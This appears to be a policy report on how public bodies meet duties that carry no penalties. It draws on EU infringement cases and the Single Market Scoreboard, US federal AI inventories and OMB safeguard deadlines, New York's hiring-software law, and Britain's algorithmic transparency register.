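Since 1997 the Commission has published a comparison of how well member states carry out single market law, now called the Single Market Scoreboard. Its best-known figure is the transposition deficit, the share of directives that a state should have written into national law but has not fully notified. In December 2025, 27 countries each had 1,022 directives due, or 27,594 transpositions in total. Governments had not finished 316 of these, an average deficit of 1.1%.

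The older figures come from the European Commission's *Internal Market Scoreboard No 26* (2013).

| Date | Average deficit | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 6.3% | The first Scoreboard appeared |
| May 2001 | 2.5% | In March, EU leaders had set a target of 1.5% |
| November 2004 | 3.6% | Ten countries had joined in May |
| November 2007 | 1.2% | In March, EU leaders had lowered the target to 1% |
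| November 2009 | 0.7% | The last figure before the Court could fine a state for this in a first case |
| November 2011 | 1.2% | The new fines had been possible for almost two years |
| November 2012 | 0.6% | The lowest level up to then |
| December 2025 | 1.1% | The deficit had risen from 0.8% a year earlier |

Fines can't explain most of this fall. The treaty change that allowed the Court to fine states in a first case over a missed directive took effect in December 2009, when the deficit had already dropped by almost nine tenths. The deficit then rose for two years. The Commission wrote in 2013 that the targets had "clearly provided an incentive", while the new fines "may also have had an impact". The Commission publishes the Scoreboard, so it had some reason to credit the targets.

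Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway apply single market rules without being EU members. Their own supervisor can take them to the EFTA Court, which cannot fine them. Between 1997 and 2006, their average deficit fell from a high of 7.8% to below 2%, much as the EU's did (European Commission, 2007). In December 2025 it was 1.0%, slightly lower than the EU's, according to the European Commission.

This suggests that governments can clear a backlog without the threat of fines, but not that ranking alone made them do it. The three countries still faced letters and court cases, and their small size makes them an imperfect comparison. The threat of fines may also have started to work before the 2009 change. In 1997 the Commission asked the Court for penalty payments in eight cases where a state had ignored a judgment, and two of them ended quickly, according to the European Commission's *Fifteenth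 annual report on monitoring the application of Community law (1997)* (1998).

Fines may matter more for how long a country stays late. In December 2025, overdue directives were 9.7 months late on average in EU countries and 22 months late in the three EFTA countries. But the EFTA average covers only 24 cases, so a few very old ones can raise it a lot.

The Scoreboard also makes governments look more punctual than they are, because almost all of the 1,022 directives are old. For the seven directives that fell due between September and November 2025, the deficit was 61.9%, or about 117 missing laws out of 189. Those made up more than a third of all overdue laws in the EU. Governments eventually pass nearly all the required laws, but usually after the deadline.

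### The Digital Services Act coordinators

The Digital Services Act divides supervision between the Commission and national authorities, much as the AI Act does. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission supervises the largest platforms and search engines under special rules and leaves smaller ones to the member states. Every country had to appoint a Digital Services Coordinator by 17 February 2024, give it powers and set penalties for companies.

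The Commission sent its first letters on 24 April 2024, less than ten weeks after the deadline. Estonia, Poland and Slovakia had no coordinator, and Cyprus, Czechia and Portugal had not given theirs the necessary powers (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). In July the Commission wrote to six more countries. By then Estonia and Slovakia had complied, as the observatory reported in *Infringement proceedings against six EU member states for their failure to designate*.

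| Country | First letter | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Slovakia | April 2024 | Complied within three months |
| Cyprus, Czechia, Poland, Portugal | April 2024 | Commission decided to go to court in May 2025 |
| Spain | July 2024 | Commission decided to go to court in May 2025 |
| Belgium, Croatia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden | July 2024 | Not among the countries referred in May 2025 |

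The Commission also sent Bulgaria a reasoned opinion on the day it announced the five court cases, according to MLex's *Five EU countries referred to top court for digital rulebook enforcement failure* (2025). Counting Bulgaria, it pursued at least 13 of the 27 member states.

Court referrals produced much less compliance than the letters did. In January 2026, eight months after the Commission announced the referrals, Polskie Radio reported that none of the five countries had yet complied. The Commission's case against Spain had reached the Court only the month before, so a referral may be little more than another warning for some time after the Commission announces it.

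Poland's parliament passed a law to set up the coordinator, but President Karol Nawrocki vetoed it on 9 January 2026, arguing that it would lead to "administrative censorship". Human rights groups and the right-wing opposition had criticised an earlier draft. According to Notes from Poland's *Polish president vetoes Orwellian law allowing blocking of online content* (2026), parliament answered those concerns and 132 experts then appealed for the law to go ahead. Seavon (2026), in *Poland's DSA Veto Shows How National Politics Can Stall EU Tech Rules*, connects the veto with American attacks on the Digital Services Act as a tool of censorship. The Commission's lawsuit against the government gives a president who opposes the law on those grounds little reason to give way, and the Court couldn't fine Poland in a first case.

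If the Commission had moved as fast over the AI authorities as it did over the coordinators, it would have sent its first letters in October 2025 and announced its first court cases in October 2026. Its experience with the coordinators suggests that early letters would have sped up a few countries that were nearly ready, such as those with a bill already in parliament, but done little where politicians disagreed about the law itself.

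### Deadlines that almost everyone misses

NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, is a test of the faster route to fines for governments that are late putting directives into national law. It requires hospitals, energy suppliers and many other organisations to manage the risk of cyberattacks and report serious ones.

EU governments had until 17 October 2024 to write the NIS2 Directive into national law. Six weeks later the European Commission sent letters to 23 of them for failing to do so fully. In May 2025 it sent reasoned opinions, the next step before court, to 19, so at most four countries had satisfied the Commission by then. In July 2026 it announced that it was taking four countries to court. Most of the others had passed their laws by then or received more time.

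The Commission referred about a sixth of the countries that had received letters over NIS2, compared with five of the 12 that received letters over the coordinators in 2024. The lower share would fit the idea that the prospect of a fine speeds governments up. But the Commission waited almost 21 months after the NIS2 deadline before referring countries, and less than 15 after the coordinator deadline, so governments had more time to finish with NIS2. The Commission may also have been more patient because so many governments were late.

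EU governments now routinely miss the deadlines for putting directives into national law. On 25 September 2026 the Commission opened cases over nine directives at once. All 27 countries had failed to finish their laws on pollution from industrial plants and livestock farms, and all but Italy had failed to do so on hydrogen and gas markets, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Twenty were late with rules against human trafficking. In total the Commission sent 156 letters, 64% of the 243 it would have sent if every country had missed all nine deadlines.

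In March 2026 the Commission sent letters to between 19 and 22 countries over each of three other directives, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), so this was not an unusually bad month.

Governments lose little by being late. A letter carries no fine, and the Commission normally asks the Court for one only if the law is still missing when it refers the case. Reaching that stage should take about a year but usually takes longer. A letter that goes to every country also embarrasses none of them. The threat of a fine may still push governments to finish before a referral, but it evidently does not make most of them finish by the deadline.

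### Why the cases are hard to learn from

The Commission doesn't pick its cases at random, so their effect is hard to measure. Suppose 20 countries miss a deadline. Ten would comply within months whatever the Commission did. Six hurry because they receive a letter. The last four have a parliament or president that opposes the law, and the Commission takes them to court.

The letter made a difference to only six of the 16 countries whose cases ended after it, but a researcher who counted those cases would credit it with all 16. Another researcher, comparing the four countries that were taken to court with those 16, would conclude that court cases slow countries down. Neither would notice a 21st country that met the deadline because it feared getting a letter.

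The European Commission chose the target areas for its current campaign against barriers in the single market partly by how enforceable the problems were. If it picks breaches that are easy to correct, its success rate will be high even if its letters add little pressure.

### What researchers have found

Börzel, Hofmann, Panke and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient*, analysed more than 6,000 infringements between 1978 and 1999 to test whether political power and the quality of administration explained why some states break EU law more than others. Powerful states broke it most, and small states with efficient bureaucracies complied best. Efficient administration also helped powerful states. Britain, whose administration was more efficient than Italy's, complied much better, although the two had similar political weight.

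The study's data include only the breaches that the Commission pursued. If the Commission tends to spare powerful states, the gap between large and small countries is wider than the data show. But large countries also have more residents and companies to send in complaints, which could make their record look worse than it is. The study is better evidence of which countries break the law than of whether the Commission's cases stop them.

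König and Mäder (2014), in *The Strategic Nature of Compliance*, modelled how governments and the Commission act on what they expect of each other. A government decides whether to carry out a directive properly, and the Commission then decides whether to act against a government that hasn't. They tested the model on data about how countries had carried out directives, including breaches that the Commission left alone. The Commission tended to hold back when a case looked costly or hard to win, and governments took advantage of this.

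This approach can allow for threats that make governments comply without a case being brought, because it compares governments that had more reason to fear a case with governments that had less. But it depends on the model accurately describing how governments weigh that risk, and a government may miss a deadline for unrelated reasons, such as the collapse of its coalition.

Fjelstul and Carrubba (2018), in *The Politics of International Oversight*, studied what happens to infringement cases between the Commission's letter and court. A case may end early because the government made an honest mistake and corrected it, because it broke the law deliberately and backed down, or because the Commission gave up. They used a formal model to predict when each outcome would occur, and compared the predictions with more than 13,000 cases from 2003 to 2013. They found both mistakes and deliberate breaches,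 with deliberate ones more common. The Commission got some of the deliberate offenders to comply, and it dropped cases it thought it would lose.

Of these studies, this one gives the best support for the view that the infringement procedure changes what governments do, because it separates cases the Commission won from cases it abandoned. It can't show how many breaches the Commission never pursued, and governments may behave differently when they expect the Commission to ignore a breach.

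There are far fewer cases of fines to study. The European Court of Auditors cites Falkner's *Fines against member states* (2015), along with work by Hofmann, Burelli and Wennerås, as finding that payments do not always end a breach. The auditors themselves found that the state changed its law in 31 of the 47 cases with payments, on average 1.3 years after the Court of Justice imposed the payment. Since these states had already ignored one judgment, the payments probably sped up the changes.

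But that average leaves out the 16 cases that were still open at the end of 2023, ten of which concerned the environment. In 13 of the 16, the state had been paying for more than three years, and in six for more than eight. Their combined bill was about €1.4 billion, of which Italy owed just over €1 billion, while the 31 closed cases had cost €259 million. A daily penalty grows for as long as the breach lasts, so the large bills don't prove that higher fines work less well. According to the Commission, these cases last so long because each judgment covers many separate breaches, some of which take years of construction to fix.

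Appointing an AI authority takes a law and some staff, so a fine would probably make a government comply faster than in the case of Italy's sewers. However, a court could impose the fine only in a second judgment.

### Fewer breaches or fewer cases?

Researchers disagree about why the Commission now opens so few cases. Kelemen and Pavone (2023), in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?*, found that new cases fell by about two thirds between 2004 and 2018, and court referrals by almost nine tenths. Using these figures and interviews with officials, they argue that the Commission's leaders chose to enforce less and moved disputes into informal talks because they feared that governments would stop supporting new EU laws if the Commission sued them.

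Börzel (2021) argues in *Why Noncompliance* that infringement cases have declined because governments have broken EU law less often since the 1990s, even though the EU gained members and passed many more laws. The number of cases would also fall if the Commission chose to pursue fewer of them, so telling the two explanations apart requires figures that the Commission's decisions don't affect.

The backlog of late directives on the Scoreboard shrank, which supports Börzel, because the Scoreboard counts what governments have notified whether or not the Commission opens a case. Complaints to the Commission support Kelemen and Pavone. The number of eligible complaints fell by only about a fifth between 2012 and 2023, but the share that the Commission pursued fell from 26.6% to 5.4%. Some of that drop came from the Commission's announcement in 2017 that it would concentrate on the most serious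 breaches. However, the share was already falling before then, and complaints are unlikely to have become so much less serious in 11 years.

Both explanations are probably partly right. If the Commission avoids conflicts with governments whose votes it needs, that would also help explain why it was patient with them over the AI authorities while it was asking them to agree to the Digital Omnibus.

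Outsiders may find it harder to follow the trend from now on. The Commission published no annual report on the application of EU law for 2024, ending a practice that began in 1983. The European Parliament regretted this in its resolution *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025*. The Commission has replaced the report with a yearly overview and separate progress reports from each commissioner.

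### From the statute book to the inspector

Infringement cases are best at getting governments to take formal steps, such as passing a law or making an appointment. When a government notifies its laws under a directive, the Commission first checks that they cover every article, and then whether their content meets the directive's requirements. The second check is slower and is sometimes skipped. In a sample of 291 deadlines, the auditors found 17 where the Commission had not done it for lack of resources and 40 where it was still unfinished, although the governments had submitted their laws by the end of 2020.

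Neither check shows the Commission whether anyone applies the law, and the Scoreboard counts an unenforced law the same as an enforced one. *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (Falkner and Treib, 2008) examined whether EU labour law was applied in Czechia, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. It found that these countries often wrote the directives into national law reasonably well, but their inspectors and courts did little to enforce them. The paper grouped them with Ireland and Italy in a "world of dead letters".

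In enforcing the Digital Services Act, the Commission considered more than whether countries had appointed a coordinator. Four of the five countries it decided to sue had already appointed one, but it objected that the coordinators lacked powers and that the countries had set no penalties for companies. Its reasons, as reproduced in *EU refers Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal to court*, do not mention staff or money, although Article 50 of the Act requires states to give their coordinators enough of both.

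Poland's broadcasting regulator, the National Broadcasting Council, raised this point about a draft of the Polish law. The draft gave the council many new tasks but no extra posts or funds, which the council said breached Article 50. The government planned 11 new positions at the competition and consumer authority and 30 at the telecoms regulator. The council was arguing for its own budget, as data protection authorities do, but the figures came from the government's impact assessment. If the president had signed a law on those terms, Poland could have met the Commission's published objections without giving the council any extra staff for its new tasks.

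## How have AI duties without penalties fared in the United States and Britain?

In late 2022, about half of the US federal agencies known to use AI had not published the list of AI uses that a presidential order required. Most large agencies now publish one, but many entries contain little information about risks and safeguards. Britain made a similar register compulsory for government departments in February 2024, and eleven months later the register held only 33 records.

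US agencies get their AI duties from Congress, the president and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide effects as of July 2025. An agency that neglects its inventory of AI uses faces no fine, and the US has no equivalent of the EU's infringement procedure.

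### How the inventory began

President Donald Trump created the AI use case inventory in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960, which required federal agencies to list their AI uses every year, share the lists with other agencies and publish them. The order exempted the military, the intelligence services and independent regulators, and it did not cover research or AI built into common commercial products. A council of the agencies' chief information officers set March 2022 as the date for publishing the lists.

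Congress wrote the duty into law in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act, and it has since outlasted a change of president. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites the order, the act and a 2025 memorandum as its legal basis.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, searched for the inventories of 220 agencies in October and November 2022. They checked the web address officials had recommended, then tried a general web search, the agency's own site and the government's AI portal. They found no inventory for 168 agencies, or 76%.

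Some of those agencies may have had no AI to report, so the researchers also looked at 49 agencies that an earlier study had found to be using machine learning by 2019. Of these, 23 had no inventory. That is probably the fairest measure of how many agencies were breaking the order, although the researchers could have missed an inventory published somewhere unusual.

The published lists also had large gaps. Customs and Border Protection had a public website about the facial recognition it uses on travellers, but its parent department left the system out of its inventory. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three of its offices but none from a fourth, which had said in 2020 that it had more than 60 AI projects.

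The rules were partly to blame. They left unclear whether an agency without AI had to publish a statement saying so, or whether a department should report for its sub-agencies. They also defined AI very broadly. An agency that wanted to comply first had to work out whether the duty covered it.

After Lawrence and colleagues released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation. One was the Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms. It seems to have posted only an explanation, because GAO found in May 2026 that it had published its first inventory that March. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the agency had been using machine learning since 2021 to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Officials told GAO that they could not determine why there had been no earlier inventory, because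 the people responsible had left and the agency had kept too few records.

### What agencies put in the lists

After agencies published their lists, GAO checked them in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), which covered 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 had given complete information on every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. For example, some did not state how far a project had progressed, and two had listed software that they later decided was not AI.

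GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories, but it cannot order agencies to act. In March 2024 the Department of Homeland Security sent GAO its latest inventory as proof that it had fixed the problems, but GAO found that gaps remained.

The inventories have grown quickly. The number of agencies reporting AI uses rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. In a November 2026 study, *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues counted 710 entries in the 2023 release, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. The government does not give each system a permanent ID number, so they matched entries by title, description and office, and checked doubtful pairs by hand. This let them trace 1,332 uses from 2024 to 2025.

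Agencies left fewer required answers blank in 2025. The share of entries with no answer on who had developed the system, for instance, fell from about one in five to under 3%. But OMB had also cut the number of questions from 62 to 36, and it dropped one on whether the AI could act without direct human involvement.

Agencies now have to answer most questions about safeguards only for deployed uses that they themselves classify as "high-impact", meaning that the output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. In 2024, agencies classified 272 of the matched uses as affecting rights or safety. A year later, they did not classify 44 of these as high-impact, so they no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them.

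Some of the 44 may have been in the wrong category in 2024. Agencies also changed their minds in the other direction, since 143 of the 1,045 matched uses they had rated as affecting neither rights nor safety did not stay in the equivalent category. But outsiders usually can't tell why a use moved. For 28 of the 44, agencies moved the use straight to "not high-impact", which needs no justification, and they gave none for 18 of those 28. Where the rules did require a reason, agencies often gave a stock one. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in the category "presumed high-impact but not high-impact".

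Das and colleagues also found that the Department of Veterans Affairs listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score in 2024, including patients' race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 the department left those fields blank, with no sign that the system had changed. Across the government, agencies reported setting up training for the people who operate the system in only 18.1% of the high-impact entries where an answer was required.

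According to the study, the inventories now show more of the range of federal AI but less about how agencies reclassify, describe and oversee any particular system. The study is based on what agencies published, and neither researchers nor other readers can tell from that whether a blank field means a safeguard is missing or only the paperwork is.

### The order whose deadlines were met

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave agencies more than a hundred AI tasks with deadlines within the first year. A year later the White House announced in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that agencies had completed all of them on schedule.

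The clearest comparison with the older duties involves OMB's guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue this guidance by October 2021, but Lawrence and colleagues found that agencies had missed all four of the act's deadlines, including this one. Biden's order then gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on largely the same subject, and OMB published it as memorandum M-24-10 on day 150, 28 March 2024. The memorandum appeared 29 months after Congress's deadline, but in May 2024 GAO judged that OMB had now done most of what Congress had asked for.

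Almost all the evidence that the order's tasks were done on time comes from the agencies that had to do them, whose reports the White House then announced. In January 2024 it announced that agencies had reported completing the 90-day tasks (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024)). In July 2024 it likewise said that agencies had "reported" completing the 270-day tasks on schedule. Some details of that work were not immediately public, according to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*.

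The best outside check is GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), which examined 13 tasks due by the end of March 2024 and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them. But GAO had chosen tasks with clear expectations. Its summary table also gives their status in June, so it doesn't confirm that agencies met the deadlines.

The guidance in turn created new duties, which large agencies met fairly well. M-24-10 required each agency to publish a plan for complying with it. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that 19 of the 24 largest agencies did so by the deadline and the other five within weeks. But Das and colleagues, citing the same assessment, report that nearly half of the agencies' plans did not explain how the agency would make its inventory comprehensive.

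President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The inventory survived because Congress had put it into law, although agencies had obeyed the order more promptly than the statute.

### The April 2026 deadline for safeguards

In April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with memorandum M-25-21, which kept many of the earlier safeguards. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply them to high-impact AI. They had to test systems before deployment, assess and monitor their impact, train operators, and give people a way to appeal. If an agency can't adequately reduce the risks, it must stop using the system (OMB). An agency can waive a safeguard that would hinder critical operations, but it must report the waiver.

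Some federal agencies met the AI risk management deadline and others clearly did not. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports answers from the agencies it contacted and the inventories they posted around that time.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them |
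| NASA | Reported compliance for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Met some requirements for two high-impact uses; gave no information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for another |
| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
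| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no update |

The Department of Veterans Affairs is the best evidence that the deadline had an effect. In the consolidated 2025 inventory, it had left the question about potential impacts blank for 94 deployed high-impact uses, which matches the total of the 90 it later completed and the four it withdrew. The entries now contain answers, but the department wrote them and nobody outside it has tested them.

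Agencies could comply more quickly by reclassifying a system. The Department of Energy moved Microsoft's Copilot assistant out of the high-impact category, so the department no longer had to show any safeguards for it. The new category may well be right for an office assistant, but the agency that would have to show the safeguards also decides whether they are required, much as European governments judge for themselves whether their AI authorities have adequate resources.

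Homeland Security updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. The department has over 50 high-impact uses at various stages, including a phone app that agents use to identify people from photographs. The update filled in most of the missing safeguard fields, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). But Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard details it had published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement returned a licence plate reader to the pilot stage, which largely exempts it from the requirements, although the department says the tool had been operating since September 2025.

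In the same update, the department retired the Hurricane Score, which the agency had used since February 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely a person in immigration proceedings was to disappear. The department did not say why, so it is unclear whether the deadline was the cause. If it was, this would be the memorandum's most important result, because it took a risky system out of use.

Homeland Security had a partial excuse, because a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days when the deadline arrived. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no reason to miss a legal obligation that everyone had known about for a year. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a group that campaigns for civil rights in technology, described the first year under M-25-21 as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice" (CDT, 2026).

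### Taking a late agency to court

Under section 706(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make decisions, American courts must compel federal agencies to take action they have "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Supreme Court set the limits of this power in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmental groups wanted the Bureau of Land Management to do more to protect possible wilderness areas in Utah from off-road vehicles. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a plaintiff must point to a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take, and that a general duty to manage land well did not qualify.

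The Court's example was a 1996 law that gave the telecoms regulator six months to write certain rules. A judge could have ordered the regulator to issue the rules promptly, but could not have dictated their content. A court can therefore make an agency comply formally after a missed deadline, but the agency still largely decides the substance.

A court could probably order an agency to publish a missing AI inventory, because publication is a discrete act and a statute now requires it. The plaintiff would also have to show that the missing inventory had harmed them. A suit over vague entries or doubtful labels would probably fail. A suit based only on an executive order would be even harder to win, since such orders normally state that they create no rights enforceable in court. The safeguards in M-25-21 come from a memorandum to agencies, which is also a weak basis for an outsider's lawsuit.

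Regulators often miss legal deadlines even when people can sue to enforce them. The Clean Air Act lets almost anyone sue the Environmental Protection Agency over a missed deadline. In 2013, William Yeatman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, looked at 200 rules that the agency had issued since 1993 under three of the act's programmes. He found that it had missed the deadline for 196 of them, by an average of 2,072 days, or more than five and a half years. The institute generally opposes heavy regulation and wanted to show the agency in a bad light, but the count rests on published dates.

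Lawsuits can still shorten a delay. Congress ordered the Food and Drug Administration to write food safety rules by 2012, and the agency missed the deadlines. The Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, sued and won in 2013. The two sides then agreed on new deadlines, from 2015 to 2016, that a court could enforce.

### A hiring law that the city barely enforced

Some AI laws fine companies but rely on a public body to look for breaches. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen candidates with software to have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. Fines start at $500, and each day of use can count as a separate breach. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023 and faces no penalty for enforcing it badly.

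The New York State Comptroller, who can audit city agencies, published a review of this work in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints in the law's first two years, and the auditors found explanations other than employers' compliance. When they placed test calls to 311, the city's helpline, three quarters of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found 17 possible cases at the same companies.

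An investigation might have cleared some of these 17 potential breaches. An employer can also decide that its software falls outside the law, in which case the missing audit is not a breach. But the difference between one and 17 is too large for borderline cases to explain. The department had formally met its duty by setting up a complaints process and carrying out a round of checks, but a company that ignored the law ran little risk of a fine.

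Candidates rarely know that software has rejected them, so they seldom have reason to complain. Short-staffed data protection authorities in Europe have the same problem when they put complaints ahead of their own investigations. The comptroller, like GAO, can only recommend changes.

### Britain's register of algorithms

Britain's nearest equivalent to the US inventory is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common form on which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools. A record covers what the tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses, how staff review its output and what could go wrong. The government introduced the standard as a voluntary scheme in 2021 and made it compulsory for government departments in February 2024, with a plan to extend it to other public bodies.

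The requirement is government policy, not statute, and a department that ignores it faces no penalty. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public and tools that deal with the public directly, such as chatbots.

In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no department had registered a tool since the standard became compulsory nine months earlier. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, conceded that the public sector had not taken transparency seriously enough. Within weeks the government published 14 records at once, either because of the press attention or because the work was already under way when the story appeared.

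In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, found only 33 records on the register as of January. It warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. Departments have published more records since then.

The US inventory has about a hundred times as many entries, but the two lists cover different things. American agencies have to report planned, piloted and retired uses, including many that only affect internal paperwork, so even a complete British register would be much shorter. A better yardstick for the British register is a survey by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, in which 37% of 87 government bodies said in 2023 that they were already using AI, though many of those tools may have been internal and outside the standard's scope. Nobody has published a count of the tools that ought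 to be on the register, so the number missing is unknown.

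## Why do public bodies meet some duties without penalties and neglect others?

Public bodies seem to meet a duty that carries no penalty mainly when it requires little beyond what they would have done anyway, or when someone with power over them is paying attention. Precise deadlines help less than one might expect. Scholars have debated for decades why states comply with some international treaties and not others, when few treaties provide for penalties, and their two main explanations lead to opposite advice.

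### Help or punishment

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties on purpose. Governments help to write the treaties they sign, so the terms reflect at least some of their interests. Officials work by routine, find it easier to follow a rule than to keep recalculating whether it is still worthwhile, and tend to feel bound by the law. When states fall short, the usual causes are unclear wording, too little money or expertise, or changes that take longer than the treaty allows. A fine fixes none of these, so it makes more sense to clarify the rules, send help and publish each country's record. Scholars call this the management view.

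One example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the gases that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after countries signed it, only about half the members had fully reported how much of these gases they used. Experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help. The members and the treaty's secretariat worked hard to improve reporting, with some success.

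Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, doubt that a good compliance record proves much. They imagine a school board member who hears equally few mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by three quarters, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may be playing easier pieces. Governments similarly avoid signing treaties they would often break. To judge a record, one has to know what Downs and colleagues call the rule's depth, which is how far it made states depart from what they would have done without it.

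On this enforcement view, rules that demand bigger changes need heavier punishment, and a model of trade shows why. Two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them by the same amount. A country that keeps its tariffs high gains until the other retaliates by raising its own again. As the agreed cuts get bigger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. In the model, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

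Supporters of both views cite oil tankers. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but for more than 20 years ships discharged between three and 30 times the legal amount. In 1978 a new agreement required tankers to have separate ballast tanks instead. Almost all owners obeyed, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. An inspector in port can see a tank, while hardly anyone sees a discharge in mid-ocean, so the case supports the management view that openness improves compliance. But port authorities could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and Downs and colleagues think this threat was essential. The agreement changed both the visibility of violations and the penalties for them, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

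They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation between states than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They warn against reading too much into an easy success. All 27 EU countries have now met the AI Act's duty to list the bodies that protect fundamental rights, but this was easy because the bodies already existed.

### How the EU combines the two

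Tallberg (2002) argues in *Paths to Compliance*, mainly using evidence from the EU, that help and punishment work best together. The Commission tries to prevent breaches by paying for some of the adjustment, giving new members extra time, arranging exchanges of officials and publishing guidelines on unclear rules. If a state still breaks the law, the Commission moves up what he calls a "management-enforcement ladder", from letters and talks to court and finally to penalty payments. People and companies can also challenge breaches in national courts, which adds a second kind of supervision.

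Tallberg (2002) found evidence that some states fall short because they lack administrative capacity, and others because they resist rules that demand costly changes. He concluded that the EU's ladder of support and escalating enforcement makes breaches temporary. That still describes most infringement cases, but in a minority even court-ordered payments have failed to end the breach.

The Commission seems to have used only its milder measures with countries that were late in naming their AI authorities. More than ten months after the AI Act's deadline, 18 countries had still not named both types of authority. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission was pursuing at least ten countries five months after the deadline for naming national coordinators. This fits Tallberg's argument that help works better when backed by a threat, but the comparison is loose because the AI Act requires more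 appointments and the Commission may not have pursued every country that was late with its coordinator.

### National habits

Falkner, Hartlapp and Treib, in *Worlds of compliance*, tested explanations from the academic literature against 91 cases of how 15 EU countries carried out six labour law directives. None explained the cases well. Two of the most popular were that countries resist rules that clash with their existing laws, and that laws take longer where many parties or institutions can block them. Both had weak explanatory power at best. The researchers called such explanations "sometimes-true theories" because each seemed to work in some countries and not in others.

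Falkner and her colleagues sorted countries into three "worlds" by how they comply with EU law. In Denmark, Finland and Sweden, obeying EU law is a goal in itself and usually outweighs domestic objections. Austria, Belgium, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain tend to comply unless a rule conflicts with domestic priorities. In France, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal, officials often do nothing until someone forces them to act. Falkner and Treib later added a fourth group, the "world of dead letters", which includes Hungary, Ireland and Italy. Countries in this group tend to pass laws but hardly enforce them.

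The AI appointments match this sorting surprisingly well. By mid-June 2026, Denmark and Finland had named both types of authority, while Sweden had only a proposal. No country in the next two groups had named both. In the world of dead letters, at least Hungary, Ireland and Italy had. This fits the typology, since countries in that group are supposed to fall short later, once inspections begin. But the groups are small, and the sorting is based on labour law from a generation ago. In data on late national laws from 1998 to 2005, the differences between the original three groups were only marginally significant.

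A government's autonomy from its parliament may explain part of the pattern. *Law and Order in the European Union* analysed breaches of EU law from 1978 to 2002 and concluded that neither the management nor the enforcement view explains why some countries commit them more often than others. Its explanation includes governments' autonomy from their parliaments. That would fit the record of Ireland and Hungary, whose governments appointed their AI authorities without a vote in parliament.

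### When one public body has to discipline another

Wilson and Rachal (1977), in *Can the government regulate itself?*, were pessimistic that one government agency can really change the behaviour of another. Agencies have allies in the legislature, the courts and interest groups. If a regulator presses too hard, an agency can seek an exemption through a lawsuit or a new law, with little effort and a good chance of success. Theories about treaties leave out this difficulty.

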